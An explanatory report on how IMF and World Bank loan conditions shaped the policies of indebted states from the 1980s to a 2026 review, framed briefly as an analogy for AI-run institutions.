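# How debt and aid conditions set the policies of sovereign states, and whether AI-run institutions could do the same to people

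## Legal sovereignty, debt and the start of structural adjustment

During the 1980s and 1990s, dozens of indebted countries, many of them in Africa and Latin America, remained legally independent while foreign lenders decided much of their economic policy. They had their own parliaments and seats at the United Nations, but their finance ministers settled budget deficits, tariffs and exchange rates with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Washington, because the next loan depended on the outcome. Conditionality means releasing a loan or aid only if the recipient adopts agreed policies. Structural adjustment is lending tied to changes in how an economy is organised, such as privatisation and freer trade, and not only to deficit cuts.

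People might similarly keep their votes, property and legal rights while AI-run institutions set the terms on which they work, borrow and receive services. These institutions are firms, agencies or markets in which AI systems make the important decisions. The debtor states kept their rights but lost much of their control, and their case is well documented.

### Sovereignty in law and autonomy in practice

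Legal sovereignty is a state's recognised right to govern itself, free of any higher legal authority. Policy autonomy is a government's practical ability to choose its own policies, including how it responds to a crisis. A government can have full legal sovereignty and very little policy autonomy. A government that signs a loan agreement keeps its power to legislate and may lawfully refuse the next agreement, but signing changes the consequences of refusing.

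Decolonisation widened this gap. The United Nations declared that a lack of political, economic or educational preparedness was no reason to delay a colony's independence. Williams (2000), in *Aid and sovereignty*, traces this principle to the older idea that a people has a right to its own state. Robert Jackson (2009), in *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory*, first published in 1987, called many of the new countries "quasi-states" because other states' recognition kept them independent, although they had yet to show much capacity for effective government. He called the externally recognised right to independence "negative sovereignty" and the capacity to govern "positive sovereignty".

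Most of these countries also needed outside money from the start. Colonial rule had built economies around exports, with foreign capital and expertise, and Fraser (2006), in *Aid-Recipient Sovereignty in Global Governance*, argues that most former colonies could not guarantee their own subsistence without public funds from richer countries. Yet for about two decades they did not lose control of policy to the extent they did in the 1980s. Mkandawire (2010) points out that the post-war economic order left governments important tools of economic management. Many donors also fitted their aid into the recipient's own development plan, and the Cold War helped recipients keep control because both blocs were courting allies. Fraser dates their loss of bargaining power to the years after 1980. Poverty and a need for aid therefore explain only part of the loss, and the rest is explained by the debts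 of the 1970s and a change in what lenders lent for.

Williams concluded that for many poor countries the substance of sovereignty had become little more than "a show". A reply, *Sovereignty, developing countries and international financial institutions* (2001), disputed his account of the causes. In this report's terms, Williams described countries that had lost policy autonomy but kept their legal status as sovereign states.

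### The two lenders

Governments founded the IMF and the World Bank at a conference in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944. IMF members pay currencies into a pool, and a country that runs short of foreign money for its imports and debts can borrow from the pool while it brings its foreign payments and receipts back into balance. The IMF began attaching conditions to its loans in the 1950s but kept them narrow for a long time. *What came before* (Best 2014) describes a 1968 debate in which IMF staff advised against conditions on government budgets, because a budget expresses a country's social priorities and the Fund should not appear to judge them. The staff considered conditions on money and credit less political.

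The World Bank lends for development, and before 1980 nearly all its loans paid for particular projects such as roads, power plants and farm schemes. Any conditions concerned the project. The Bank rarely gave general support for a government's budget or imports, and Best names India, Pakistan and Bangladesh as the main cases.

Poor countries could also borrow on very easy terms in the late 1970s. The IMF sold part of its gold and lent the profits through a Trust Fund to 55 low-income countries at 0.5 percent interest. According to the IMF, a borrower only had to show that it needed the money and was making a reasonable effort to correct its deficit.

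This restraint had earlier exceptions. Fraser recounts how in the 1950s the United States, which bought half of Bolivia's tin, used aid to the country's revolutionary government to win an oil code drafted by American-funded lawyers, along with an IMF programme of thorough liberalisation. The policies of the 1980s were already available in Washington, but they were not used in dozens of countries at once until later.

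A member's votes in both institutions depend largely on how much money it puts in. Each IMF member has a quota, based largely on the size of its economy, which determines how much it pays in, how much it may borrow and how many votes it has. In the 1980s a member had 250 basic votes and one more for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDR) of quota. The SDR is the IMF's unit of account and was worth roughly a dollar in 1985. By that rule India had about 22,300 votes in 1985 and Zaire about 3,200. The United States had close to a fifth of the total. World Bank votes depend on shareholdings in much the same way, and the United States was the largest shareholder there as well.

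A fifth of the votes is enough to block some IMF decisions, because they need a majority of 85 percent. In December 1979 the managing director, Jacques de Larosière, proposed selling more gold, partly to subsidise the interest on loans. American law forbade using the gold to benefit only some members, and supporters of the plan dropped it without a vote once they saw that it would fail. Sub-Saharan Africa had two of the more than twenty seats on the IMF's executive board, according to the IMF's *Looking to the Future*.

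### How the debt crisis came about

The borrowing began after the oil price rise of 1973–74, when oil exporters deposited their earnings in large Western banks and the banks lent the money to developing countries, many of which had to pay more for fuel. For a while inflation exceeded the interest rate, so borrowers repaid less in purchasing power than they had received. Western governments and international institutions encouraged the lending, according to the IMF's *Crisis and Strategy*, a chapter of its official history. The banks were willing to lend. In a 1981 survey of 52 leading banks, 71 percent expected to do better on bad debts abroad than at home over the next four to five years. Borrowing governments put too much of the money into poor investments or everyday spending.

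The interest rate on much of this debt moved with short-term rates in the United States, so the borrowers were exposed to decisions made there. The IMF's *The Crisis Erupts* gives figures for several shocks that hit them between mid-1979 and mid-1982. Oil prices rose again. In 1978 developing countries without their own oil spent the equivalent of 15 percent of their export earnings on net oil imports. By 1980 the figure was almost 23 percent, and they borrowed to cover much of the increase. Paul Volcker, the new chairman of the US Federal Reserve, then raised interest rates to stop American inflation, and short-term rates climbed from 9.5 percent in August 1979 to more than 16 percent in May 1981. Recession followed in the industrial countries, and their imports from developing countries fell by 8.6 percent a year in 1981–82. The dollar also rose by a quarter, which hurt the debtors because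 they owed more in dollars than they held.

Falling export prices multiplied the effect of the interest rates. A country pays its foreign debts with what it sells abroad, so its real interest rate depends on the price of its exports. If a coffee exporter borrows at 13 percent and the price of coffee falls by 5 percent over the year, its debt grows by 19 percent measured in sacks of coffee (1.13 divided by 0.95). One estimate in *The Crisis Erupts* puts the average real rate for capital-importing developing countries, calculated in this way, at minus 5.3 percent in 1978–80 and plus 17.8 percent in 1981–82. Debts that had been shrinking in real terms began to grow faster than most export sectors could.

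The terms of trade of many commodity exporters (their export prices relative to their import prices) kept falling long afterwards. In *External economic indicators*, a table of World Bank data that sets 1987 at 100, Tanzania's fell from 126 in 1985 to 83 in 1995 and Burundi's fell from 133 to 52, while Mozambique's rose slightly.

Poland was the first to stop paying on schedule, in March 1981. On August 20, 1982, Mexico's finance minister told bankers in New York that he could not repay the principal due the following Monday. The IMF's *The Mexican Crisis* notes that Mexico had been borrowing heavily from commercial lenders since the early 1970s, mostly in dollars. A default by Mexico and the other large Latin American debtors would have bankrupted the Western banking sector, according to *1982* (2023), a book chapter that draws on interviews with officials who managed the crisis. The rescue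 therefore protected the creditors at least as much as the debtors.

At a private dinner in New York in January 1982, de Larosière set out the bargain that would later govern lending. He asked the heads of the big American banks to keep lending to countries that adopted suitable programmes, and to rely on the IMF to insist on the policies. The IMF's own loans usually covered only a small part of a country's deficit, so its influence came from other lenders, who waited for its approval before lending.

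The IMF's historians hold that every country in the debt crisis had been following unsustainable policies, a judgement in which the IMF has an obvious stake. They also trace the external shocks to policy conflicts among the industrial countries. They cite work by Barbara Stallings from 1983 that put most of the blame on domestic policy in Argentina and Chile but gave outside shocks a larger part in Mexico and Brazil. South Korea is the best evidence that domestic policy mattered. It was the world's fourth-largest debtor at the start of the 1980s, but it adjusted early, never rescheduled its debt, and was paying it off by 1987.

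Africa's debt crisis involved much smaller sums than Latin America's. *Accelerated Development in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Berg, Amoako and colleagues, 1981) reports that the region's foreign debt rose from $6 billion in 1970 to $32 billion in 1979, while payments on it rose from 6 to 12 percent of export earnings. African governments owed most of this debt to other governments and international institutions, and much less to commercial banks. Lending was therefore unusually concentrated, with the same few parties holding the old debt, supplying the new money and writing the conditions.

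### The first adjustment loans and the Berg report

The World Bank turned to policy lending shortly before the crisis broke. Howard Stein, in *Africa and the making of adjustment*, credits this to Ernest Stern, the Bank's vice president for operations, who in May 1979 persuaded its president, Robert McNamara, to offer loans to countries that would reorganise their economies around exports. The Bank's founding articles allowed general loans only in "exceptional" cases. Senior staff got round this by agreeing with the board that a country with an IMF programme counted as exceptional. An IMF agreement soon became the way to get World Bank money and much bilateral aid. The first structural adjustment loans followed in 1980, with Senegal among the early borrowers. Green, in *A Cloth Untrue*, finds forerunners in Togo and Madagascar in the late 1970s.

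The Berg report of 1981 argued for applying this lending across Africa. It began in the autumn of 1979, when the governors who represented African governments at the World Bank, alarmed by their countries' prospects, requested a study of what had gone wrong and a programme to help. Elliot Berg, an economist at the University of Michigan, led the work.

Berg and colleagues acknowledged that Africa had started with few trained people, fragile politics and difficult climates, and that world markets had turned against it. But they singled out three policy faults. Overvalued currencies and trade protection favoured industry and penalised farmers, who received less local money for their export crops and competed with artificially cheap food imports. Governments had taken on more than their administrations could manage. Prices and taxes were consistently biased against agriculture. Berg and colleagues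 put policy first because governments could change their own policies, but not rainfall or copper prices.

The report recommended that donors double aid in real terms, from $4.9 billion to $9.1 billion a year by the end of the 1980s. It estimated that this aid, combined with reform, could bring growth of almost 2.5 percent a year per person, and that growth would be zero or negative if nothing changed. According to the report, governments would have to accept that more aid would be hard to find without reform. Over the next two decades, donors and lenders largely tied aid to reform in this way. The report offered advice and disclaimed any single strategy for so varied a continent, but the people giving the advice worked for a lender.

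Two early chapters of the report deal with the structural causes of African weakness and with external shocks, so Stein goes too far in saying that it almost entirely ignored those causes. A better objection is that the report built its programme around the part of the problem that lay with African governments. Best adds an awkward detail about Berg, who had written in 1963 that it was "not the business of outsiders" to quarrel with the goals of African socialists.

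African governments had a rival plan, the Lagos Plan of Action, which their heads of state had adopted in April 1980 and which aimed at self-reliance and regional integration by 2000. Berg and colleagues presented their proposals as a way to pay for those goals, but the ministers responsible for planning disagreed. They met in Tripoli and issued the *Declaration of Tripoli on the World Bank Report*. The ECA Conference of Ministers' *Draft resolution on the World Bank report* (1982) rejected the central prescription, a strategy built on exporting raw materials. The ministers held that such strategies had not helped African countries restructure their economies and could not do so. They had the legal authority to choose the Lagos Plan but not the money to carry it out.

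### The American push of 1985–87

The IMF lent Africa a net $4.4 billion between 1980 and 1983, by Stein's figures, and by the middle of the decade repayments were coming due from countries that had not recovered. The World Bank stepped in, raising structural adjustment from 13 percent of its commitments to the region in 1980–83 to 36 percent in 1984–87. In the later period the Bank lent $4.7 billion while the IMF took out $3.22 billion, so a good part of the Bank's lending in effect repaid the IMF's earlier loans.

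The United States wanted to take structural lending further. In April 1985 V.P. Singh, India's finance minister, suggested relending about SDR 3 billion that poor countries were due to repay to the old Trust Fund. James Baker, the American Treasury secretary, supported the idea in June and asked that the World Bank take part, so that the new loans would come with structural reforms. That September Charles Dallara, the American director at the IMF, proposed that the IMF, the World Bank and the borrower negotiate a single joint programme that would reach well beyond the IMF's expertise.

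E.I.M. Mtei of Tanzania led the opposition for the low-income countries. He argued that years of austerity had already depressed their economies and that more would be counterproductive. In his view, the programmes had failed chiefly because the money was too little and came too late. He also warned that joint negotiation would let each lender hold back its loan until the other was satisfied. Dallara replied that the real problem was slow reform.

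Other large shareholders would not support joint negotiation, so the Americans settled for a shared planning document, the Policy Framework Paper, which the borrower would draw up with both institutions. Mtei lost on the terms of the loans. The majority accepted numerical benchmarks, and the staff understood that borrowers would have to do more than the Trust Fund had ever required. The IMF opened its Structural Adjustment Facility in 1986 and a much larger "enhanced" version in 1987. The United States could not dictate the design with a fifth of the votes, but the borrowers' directors could do little more than choose which of the lenders' proposals to resist.

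### Measuring aid dependence

*Aid Dependence and Governance* (Bräutigam 2021), a study that dates from 2000, defines a country as aid dependent when it cannot perform many core functions of government without foreign money and expertise. No statistic measures this directly, so researchers use the ratio of aid to national income as a proxy, often with 10 percent as the threshold.

Figures for 1980 and 1994 bracket the period. The aid columns below come from *External economic indicators*. The middle column comes from the FAO's *Characteristics of the least developed economies in 1989* and shows the excess of imports over exports. This measure is broader than aid because it covers all the outside money a country needs to fill that gap.

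| Country | Aid, % of national income, 1980 | Import gap, % of GDP, 1989 | Aid, % of national income, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | 8.4 | 53 | 101.0 |
| Tanzania | 12.4 | 26 | 29.9 |
| Ethiopia | 4.7 | 8 | 22.7 |

Malawi's figure rose from 12.6 to 38.0 percent over the same years. The average for low-income countries other than China and India rose from 4.1 to 12.6 percent.

The figure can exceed 100 percent because aid comes from abroad and is not counted in what a country earns. In Mozambique, war had drastically reduced those earnings. The World Bank's *World Development Report 1996. Statistical Annex* (1996) gives nearly the same figure for Mozambique, 100.1 percent, and a higher one, 123.4 percent, for Rwanda in the year of the genocide.

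The ratio of aid to national income can also rise without any new aid. Statisticians convert national income into dollars at the exchange rate, so a devaluation, which lenders often requested, makes the economy look smaller and the aid look larger relative to it. If aid is $1 billion and national income is $10 billion, the ratio is 10 percent. If a devaluation halves the dollar value of that income, the ratio becomes 20 percent. Devaluation probably explains some of the rise between 1980 and 1994. The ratio also omits the second half of Bräutigam's definition, the reliance on foreign experts, and does not measure who makes the decisions.

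### Timeline to 2000

- 1979: McNamara proposed lending for structural adjustment in May. African governors asked the World Bank for a study of their economies in the autumn.
- 1980: African heads of state adopted the Lagos Plan of Action, and the World Bank made its first structural adjustment loans.
- 1981: Poland told its banks that it could not pay. The World Bank published the Berg report.
- 1982: African planning ministers rejected the report's strategy. Mexico ran out of money to repay its banks in August.
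- 1985: Baker presented a plan for the debtor countries that gave the World Bank a larger role.
- 1986–87: The IMF opened its two structural adjustment facilities for poor countries.
- 1989: The Brady Plan, which took its name from Baker's successor at the Treasury, brought reductions in debts to commercial banks and, by the IMF's account, ended that part of the crisis.
- 1990: The World Bank restored poverty reduction as a leading aim.
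- Mid-1990s: Critics inside and outside the IMF asked whether its conditions suited poor countries at all.
- 1996: The IMF and World Bank launched a joint scheme of debt relief for heavily indebted poor countries.
- 1999: The IMF replaced its enhanced structural adjustment facility with one that required borrowers to write their own poverty reduction strategies.
- 2000: By the end of the year 22 countries had qualified for relief under the joint scheme.

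## How a loan carried policy conditions, and how many policies they covered

The IMF pays out a loan in instalments, called tranches, and checks what the government has done before deciding whether to pay more. Its conditions get most of their force from this, because a government that doesn't meet them can lose the rest of the loan. The procedure has changed little in outline since the 1980s, and a current loan to Pakistan shows how it works.

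### From the first mission to the last tranche

A government running short of foreign money asks the IMF for help. The IMF sends a mission, a team of staff who spend a week or two with the finance ministry and the central bank. They estimate how much money the country lacks and bargain with officials over how much of the gap new loans will cover and how much the government will close by changing its policies. If they reach a deal, they announce a staff-level agreement. The government sets out the agreed policies in a Letter of Intent and takes any prior actions, which are measures the staff want completed before the executive board meets. If the board approves the agreement, it takes effect and the IMF pays out the first tranche of the loan.

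Killick (1992), in *Continuity and Change in IMF Programme Design, 1982-92*, reports that during the debt crisis, for a few years from 1983, the Fund often held back a programme for a heavily indebted country until the commercial banks had committed to debt relief.

The IMF's board approved Pakistan's 37-month loan on September 25, 2024, under the Extended Fund Facility, which the IMF introduced in 1974 for programmes lasting several years. The third review took place in the first half of 2026. Most of the dates below come from the IMF's *Pakistan* (2026), and the payment date comes from the State Bank of Pakistan's *SBP has received about US$1.3 billion under the IMF's EFF and RSF* (2026).

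| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| February 25 – March 2 | A mission holds talks in Islamabad and Karachi, which then continue online |
| April 23 | The staff complete their report to the board |
| May 8 | The board completes the review and releases the next tranche |
| May 12 | Pakistan's central bank receives the money |
| May 13–20 | IMF staff return to discuss the next budget |
| September 23 – October 7 | The next mission ends in a staff-level agreement on the fourth review |

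The team for the February talks had thirteen members, including two from the IMF's legal department and three who work in Islamabad. The tranche of SDR 760 million, or about $1.1 billion, arrived eleven weeks after the mission began and brought the total to SDR 3,040 million. The next staff visit started the day after the money arrived. A smaller loan for climate measures runs alongside this one and has its own list of reforms.

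A government that misses a binding condition can ask the board for a waiver. It can also ask for changes to its targets while the loan is running, and the board decides whether to grant them. Making the request may itself harm a country's reputation in international markets, according to *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014* (Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King, 2016). Pakistan asked for a waiver at its second review and for changes to its targets at both the first and the second, according to the IMF's *Pakistan* (2025). It will receive its last tranche in 2027 if the remaining reviews go well.

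### Numerical targets and required reforms

A quantitative condition sets a number, such as a ceiling on government borrowing, and lets the government decide how to meet it, while a structural condition requires a particular reform. Suppose a government has promised to cut its deficit from 5 to 3 percent of national income. If that is the only condition, it can tax high incomes, raise the price of fuel or stop building roads. If the programme also requires parliament to raise value added tax, the government loses much of that choice. Kentikelenis and colleagues call this freedom to choose instruments "policy space", and it is the part of policy autonomy that structural conditions reduce most directly.

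Conditions also differ in how strictly they bind.

| Type of condition | What the government has to do | What happens if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Prior action | Complete a measure before the board meets | The board does not approve the loan or complete the review |
| Quantitative performance criterion | Meet a numerical target | Payment stops unless the board grants a waiver |
| Indicative target | Meet a numerical target | The staff take the failure into account at the review |
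| Structural performance criterion (until 2009) | Adopt a reform by a set date | Payment stops unless the board grants a waiver |
| Structural benchmark | Adopt a reform by a set date | The staff take the failure into account at the review |

A government cannot ignore a benchmark, because the same IMF staff will negotiate the next stage of the loan. Killick quotes the IMF's 1990 explanation that a missed benchmark would "indicate the need for policy adjustments" in the following year's programme, which he calls diplomatic language.

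Sri Lanka's 2026 review included most of these types of condition. The Central Bank of Sri Lanka's *IMF Executive Board Completes the Combined Fifth and Sixth Reviews* records that the government had taken the prior actions, setting fuel and electricity prices high enough to cover costs. It had met all the numerical criteria for the end of 2025 and most of the structural benchmarks, some of them late. But it had broken two standing criteria, which barred new arrears on foreign payments and new import restrictions. The IMF board still released about $695 million.

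The loan that the IMF approved for Cameroon in September 1988 combined financial targets with structural reforms. Killick found that the reforms included a forestry plan, changes to the protection of industry, a restructuring of the commercial banks and higher taxes on petroleum products. None of these was a performance criterion, meaning a condition Cameroon had to meet to receive the loan payments. Those conditions were ceilings on domestic credit, credit to the government and new foreign debt, and a minimum reduction in overdue foreign payments.

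Even so, the IMF had never left the means entirely to governments. Many programmes included exchange rate measures, such as devaluation. Killick cites calculations by Jacques Polak, a former IMF research director, that the share of programmes with such measures rose from 32 percent in 1963–72 to 82 percent in 1981–83, and later to nearly all, leaving aside countries in currency unions. A former deputy director of the Fund's Africa department wrote that once a mission had settled the size of a spending cut, it had to go through the budget "line by line" with officials to find the savings. The IMF's official position was still that the government chose what to cut.

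The IMF had good reasons to care how governments met their targets. When governments chose what to cut, they tended to cut investment first and then maintenance and supplies, because stopping work on a road was easier than dismissing civil servants or shrinking the army. A country could meet its target this way but damage its growth. Killick reports that IMF staff came to criticise their earlier programmes as "quick fixes" that relied too much on spending totals. A smaller cut that spared productive spending might improve the balance of payments as much as a larger one that did not.

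The Group of 24, which represents developing countries at the IMF, had also complained that the Fund's programmes squeezed demand and neglected the deeper causes of payment problems, such as weak production for export. But these countries did not want more conditions, and in 1979 they won guidelines meant to restrict performance criteria to a few macroeconomic variables. By the end of the decade the Fund had accepted much of their diagnosis, and it responded by writing structural reforms into more of its programmes. Killick sorts these reforms into three types: widening the role of markets and private firms, making the public sector more efficient, and raising more money at home. They included freeing prices, selling or closing state companies, cutting the civil service, and reforming taxes and banks.

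### Why the policies appear under the government's name

The IMF has adopted three sets of guidelines on conditionality, in 1968, 1979 and 2002, according to the IMF's *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025). Under the 1979 and 2002 guidelines, a loan arrangement is a decision by the IMF's executive board to let a member draw money on stated terms, not an international agreement, and staff should avoid contractual language in the documents.

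A government that abandons its programme therefore breaks no treaty. It still has to repay what it has borrowed, but the Fund responds to a broken policy promise by withholding the next instalment of the loan. Lending on these terms can take away much of a government's control over policy while leaving its legal sovereignty intact.

The Letter of Intent fits the same design. Because the borrower has no contract in which to promise policies to the lender, the government announces its intentions in its own name and the board decides whether they deserve support. In Pakistan's 2026 documents, the letter is two pages long and is followed by a thirty-page memorandum describing the policies, then a technical memorandum. Under the 2002 guidelines, the authorities prepare these documents with help from IMF staff.

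The form of a condition also determines who is responsible for the policy choices. For its first four decades, the IMF followed what its officials called the doctrine of economic neutrality, which left the choice of taxes and spending cuts to the government. This made sense while conditions were mostly numerical, but it became harder to maintain once programmes specified a particular tax or a company to be sold.

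The IMF later came to believe that reforms last only if the borrower is committed to them. It made this commitment, which it called "ownership", one of its principles, and the government's signature was now also meant to show it. But a minister signs the same letter whether the policy was the minister's own idea or was required for the loan, and nobody can tell which from the text. Kentikelenis and colleagues do not try to separate the two.

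### The World Bank's loans and the joint framework

The World Bank paid out its adjustment loans in tranches too. Their conditions were structural from the start, covering areas such as tariffs, farm prices and the management of state companies. The loans gave the Bank, in Killick's phrase, "a seat at the table" when debtor governments made economic policy. The IMF did not want the Bank to overshadow it, and this rivalry was one reason the IMF adopted structural conditions too.

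The Policy Framework Paper combined the IMF's and World Bank's plans for a low-income country into a three-year programme. Each year the IMF turned part of it into specific conditions. Under the enhanced structural adjustment facility, these conditions were demanding, with benchmarks every quarter and performance criteria every half-year. In return, a country could usually borrow up to 250 percent of its quota at a heavily subsidised interest rate. The earlier facility had offered at most 70 percent.

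Killick says only that the borrowing government was "supposed" to write the Policy Framework Paper as an equal partner of the two lenders. Whoever wrote it, the framework left African governments with few alternatives inside the IMF. By Killick's figures, all 19 IMF loans running in sub-Saharan Africa at the end of 1991 came from the two structural adjustment facilities, and so were based on a Policy Framework Paper. These facilities gave the poorest borrowers the cheapest loans, but with the broadest conditions. Developing countries elsewhere were more likely to have a stand-by arrangement, the IMF's ordinary short loan, in which structural provisions were fewer and rarely binding.

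The IMF also sent 194 experts and consultants to 65 countries in the financial year 1990/91, many of them to work in central banks and on bank regulation. Killick writes that the IMF commonly required governments to accept such help before it would agree to a programme, and used the experts to improve how governments carried out and monitored its measures.

### Pakistan's budget of 2026

Some IMF conditions now require action by a country's parliament. The Standard's *IMF Unveils New Structural Benchmarks for Pakistan* (2026) lists the reforms the IMF set out when it completed the third review in May. One required Pakistan's parliament to approve the budget for the coming fiscal year "in line with IMF staff agreement to meet program targets".

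The main target was an underlying primary surplus of 2 percent of GDP. This means that revenue had to exceed all spending except interest by that amount, not counting one-off items such as asset sales. Interest takes up so much of Pakistan's budget that the IMF still projected an overall deficit of 3.4 percent of GDP, which would add to the government's debt.

IMF staff discussed the budget strategy in Pakistan from May 13 to 20, and the government reaffirmed its commitment to the 2 percent surplus, The Standard's *IMF Concludes Pakistan Visit after Talks on Upcoming Budget* (2026) reports. Finance Minister Muhammad Aurangzeb presented the budget to the National Assembly about three weeks later, on June 12, with a primary surplus of 2 percent. Officials told the Assembly's finance committee that they had drawn up the budget within the framework of the IMF programme. According to the National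 Assembly of Pakistan, the committee's chairman asked why citizens should pay additional taxes while the government ran large primary surpluses and squeezed development spending to meet the programme's requirements. The Assembly then passed the finance bill and rejected all 63 opposition amendments, The Express Tribune's *Finance Bill 2026 sails through National Assembly after days of debate* (2026) reports.

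The rejected amendments are weak evidence of outside control, because a government with a majority usually defeats the opposition's amendments to its budget. The timing is stronger evidence, because ministers had agreed on the surplus with IMF staff before parliament saw the bill. A vote for a different figure would also have put the next loan instalment at risk.

The condition was only a benchmark, so missing it would not have stopped payment automatically. It also left room for choice within the budget total, and Aurangzeb used some of it to propose large cuts in taxes on salaried workers and property. But IMF staff still made recommendations after parliament had passed the budget. In October, they recommended that Pakistan promptly end a fuel support scheme and said that any future support should fit within that budget (IMF, 2026).

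Under other benchmarks from the same review, Pakistan was to stop favouring state companies in public contracts awarded without competition and to select the senior managers of its anti-corruption agency on merit. It was also to phase out tax incentives in special economic zones, adjust gas and electricity prices on fixed dates, and raise cash payments to poor families in line with inflation. Dawn's commentary *The lender that governs* objects that the IMF was never designed to micromanage economies and that its own doctrine calls for few conditions, all tied to the balance of payments. Energy prices, which affect the budget and the import bill, meet that test more easily than the selection of anti-corruption managers, which affects the supply of dollars much less directly.

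Earlier loans also set conditions on parliaments. In 2010, according to Kentikelenis and colleagues, Romania's constitutional court struck down pension measures in the country's programme that included a 15 percent cut. A few months later the package came back as a prior action requiring parliament to approve pension reform legislation. Parliament eventually passed it over the president's objection. A prior action is stricter than Pakistan's benchmark because the board will not act until the measure is complete.

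### What researchers found when they counted the conditions

Individual cases like these cannot show what was typical, so Kentikelenis and colleagues recorded every condition they found in 4,590 loan documents, including staff reports, Letters of Intent and policy memoranda. The total was 55,465 conditions in 131 countries between 1985 and 2014.

The number of conditions grew from the late 1980s. Between 1996 and 2007, the median country with a programme had about 42 conditions in force in a given year. The median fell to between 33 and 35 after the 2008 financial crisis, then rose to 44 in 2014. Russia in 1998 and Ukraine in 1999 each had over 140.

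Most conditions were quantitative throughout. Structural conditions rose from a very low level in the mid-1980s to an average of about 16 per programme in 1998–99, when the IMF faced its harshest criticism after demanding wide-ranging reforms in the Asian financial crisis. The average then fell to around 12 and stayed there for several years, dropped sharply in 2008 and was back at 12.1 in 2014.

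Mauritania had IMF programmes in 25 of the 30 years and accumulated 1,058 conditions. That is about 42 for each year under a programme, close to the median for the period after 1996, so its programmes were not exceptionally detailed. The total is high because the programmes hardly ever stopped, and a government in that position spends decades reporting to the same lender. China had a single one-year loan in 1986–87, with 28 conditions, and no programmes after that.

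The researchers also sorted the conditions by subject and worked out how many programmes had at least one condition in each area.

| Policy area | Share of programmes in an earlier period | Share in later years |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 70–80% (mid- and late 1990s) | 50–60% |
| Labour, including public wages | About 50% or more (1994–2007) | 25–40% |
| Poverty reduction and social spending | Under 10% (until 1997) | About 70% (since 2012) |

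From 1990 to 2004, more than 80 percent of programmes also required countries to open their trade or finance to the outside world. These conditions later became less common, in part because the IMF changed its mind about the free movement of capital. In 2014, 63 percent of programmes required changes to institutions such as legal systems, business regulation or competition law.

Kentikelenis and colleagues suggest that the share fell in some areas because the IMF had run out of things to ask for, rather than because it had become more restrained. They test this by comparing long-standing borrowers with newer ones. The 23 countries that had spent at least 19 years in programmes had a median of two conditions a year on state-owned companies before 2009 and none afterwards. Countries with little earlier experience of the IMF had a median of one a year after 2009. This fits the idea that the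 old borrowers had already sold or reorganised their companies, but the two groups' medians after 2009 differ by only one condition a year.

### Streamlining and the charge of hypocrisy

In 2001 the IMF accepted that its conditions had spread too far and began what it called streamlining, an effort that included the 2002 guidelines. It adopted principles for future programmes, including ownership, fitting the programme to the country, and parsimony, which meant asking only for what the programme needed. In 2009 the IMF abolished structural performance criteria, so a missed reform no longer stopped a payment by itself. In a 2012 review, it concluded that conditions had "generally been appropriately streamlined". Christine Lagarde, then the managing director, said "We don't do that any more" to dismiss a question about structural adjustment in 2014.

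In 2007 the IMF's own Independent Evaluation Office found that loan conditions were still very detailed, that they often did not seem critical to the programme, and that borrowers often found them intrusive.

Kentikelenis and colleagues go further and accuse the IMF of "organised hypocrisy". They take the term from the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson, who argued that an institution facing incompatible demands may satisfy some people with words and others with actions. The IMF's powerful shareholders want strict programmes and its critics want lenient ones. They argue that the Fund kept its programmes much as they were but described them differently. In 1999 it renamed its loan for poor countries and added minimum levels of social spending. It then advertised its programmes as streamlined and, after 2008, as flexible. The researchers call this an *escalating* commitment because each claim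 of change made it more embarrassing for the Fund to admit that little had changed, which led it to make another claim.

They found 472 conditions in 29 African countries since 2000 that set a floor under spending on health, education and similar services. These floors were almost always non-binding, and governments missed nearly half of the 362 with known results. The governments with the worst records on these floors consistently met their targets for the budget balance, and often beat them by a wide margin.

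Kentikelenis and colleagues infer that the IMF's concern for the poor came second to its financial targets, and the difference in enforcement supports this. They also suggest that tight budget targets left too little money for the social floors, but the figures fit this less well. A government that beat its deficit target by a wide margin could have spent more on clinics and still met the target. The figures don't show why it didn't. It may have lacked the staff to spend the money, preferred to spend it elsewhere, or kept a large margin for fear of missing the deficit target.

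The IMF had disputed the accuracy of earlier studies that reached similar conclusions. It pointed to the social spending floors as proof of its concern, and a 2013 study by its staff found that spending on social services rose in low-income countries with IMF programmes. The IMF also said it no longer relied on ceilings for public wages. Kentikelenis and colleagues respond with examples of such ceilings in Côte d'Ivoire, Honduras and Moldova after 2008, though all were non-binding.

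The numbers are strong evidence against the claim that structural adjustment had ended, but weaker evidence that the IMF had returned to its earlier practices. The average of 12.1 structural conditions in 2014 was the same as in 2001–07 and about a quarter below the peak, and fewer of them could stop a payment by themselves. Only 35 programmes were running that year. "Hypocrisy" also implies something about what IMF officials knew and intended, and a database of loan conditions contains no evidence on that. Kentikelenis and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown who inside the IMF produced the rhetoric, or how.

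Counting conditions has other limits, most of which researchers who use it acknowledge. Selling the national telephone company counts as one condition, and so does publishing a plan. If IMF staff divide one reform into four steps, the count rises by three, though the government has no more to do. A single deficit ceiling may also constrain a country more than a dozen structural benchmarks do, depending on where the staff set it. The count includes conditions that some ministers requested so that they could blame the IMF for reforms they wanted, and conditions from programmes that broke down before the government had carried out much of them. It leaves out advice and technical assistance, although a foreign adviser in the central bank may influence policy without any written condition. It is a good measure of how many subjects a government had to discuss with its lender.

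### The 2026 review of conditionality

Conditionality still affects much of the world. Nahida, writing for Christian Aid, counts 86 countries that owed money to the IMF in October 2025, including 18 of the 26 poorest. The Fund's conditions are also still detailed. *Designing Expenditure Policy Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (Hanedar and Munkacsi, 2025) covers only conditions on public spending, such as those on pensions, energy subsidies and wages. It counts about 1,400 of them in 105 programmes that the board approved between 2002 and July 2021, or around 13 per programme.

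In 2025 the IMF began its first general review of conditionality since the pandemic, covering 132 programmes that its board approved between 2018 and 2024. In its notice of a public consultation, the IMF (2026) said that programmes should aim, among other things, to "rebuild policy space". Here "policy space" appears to mean room in the budget for a government to respond to the next shock. Kentikelenis and colleagues use the term to mean freedom from conditions that prescribe particular policy instruments. A programme can increase room in the budget by reducing that freedom, for instance when it requires a government to raise a particular tax.

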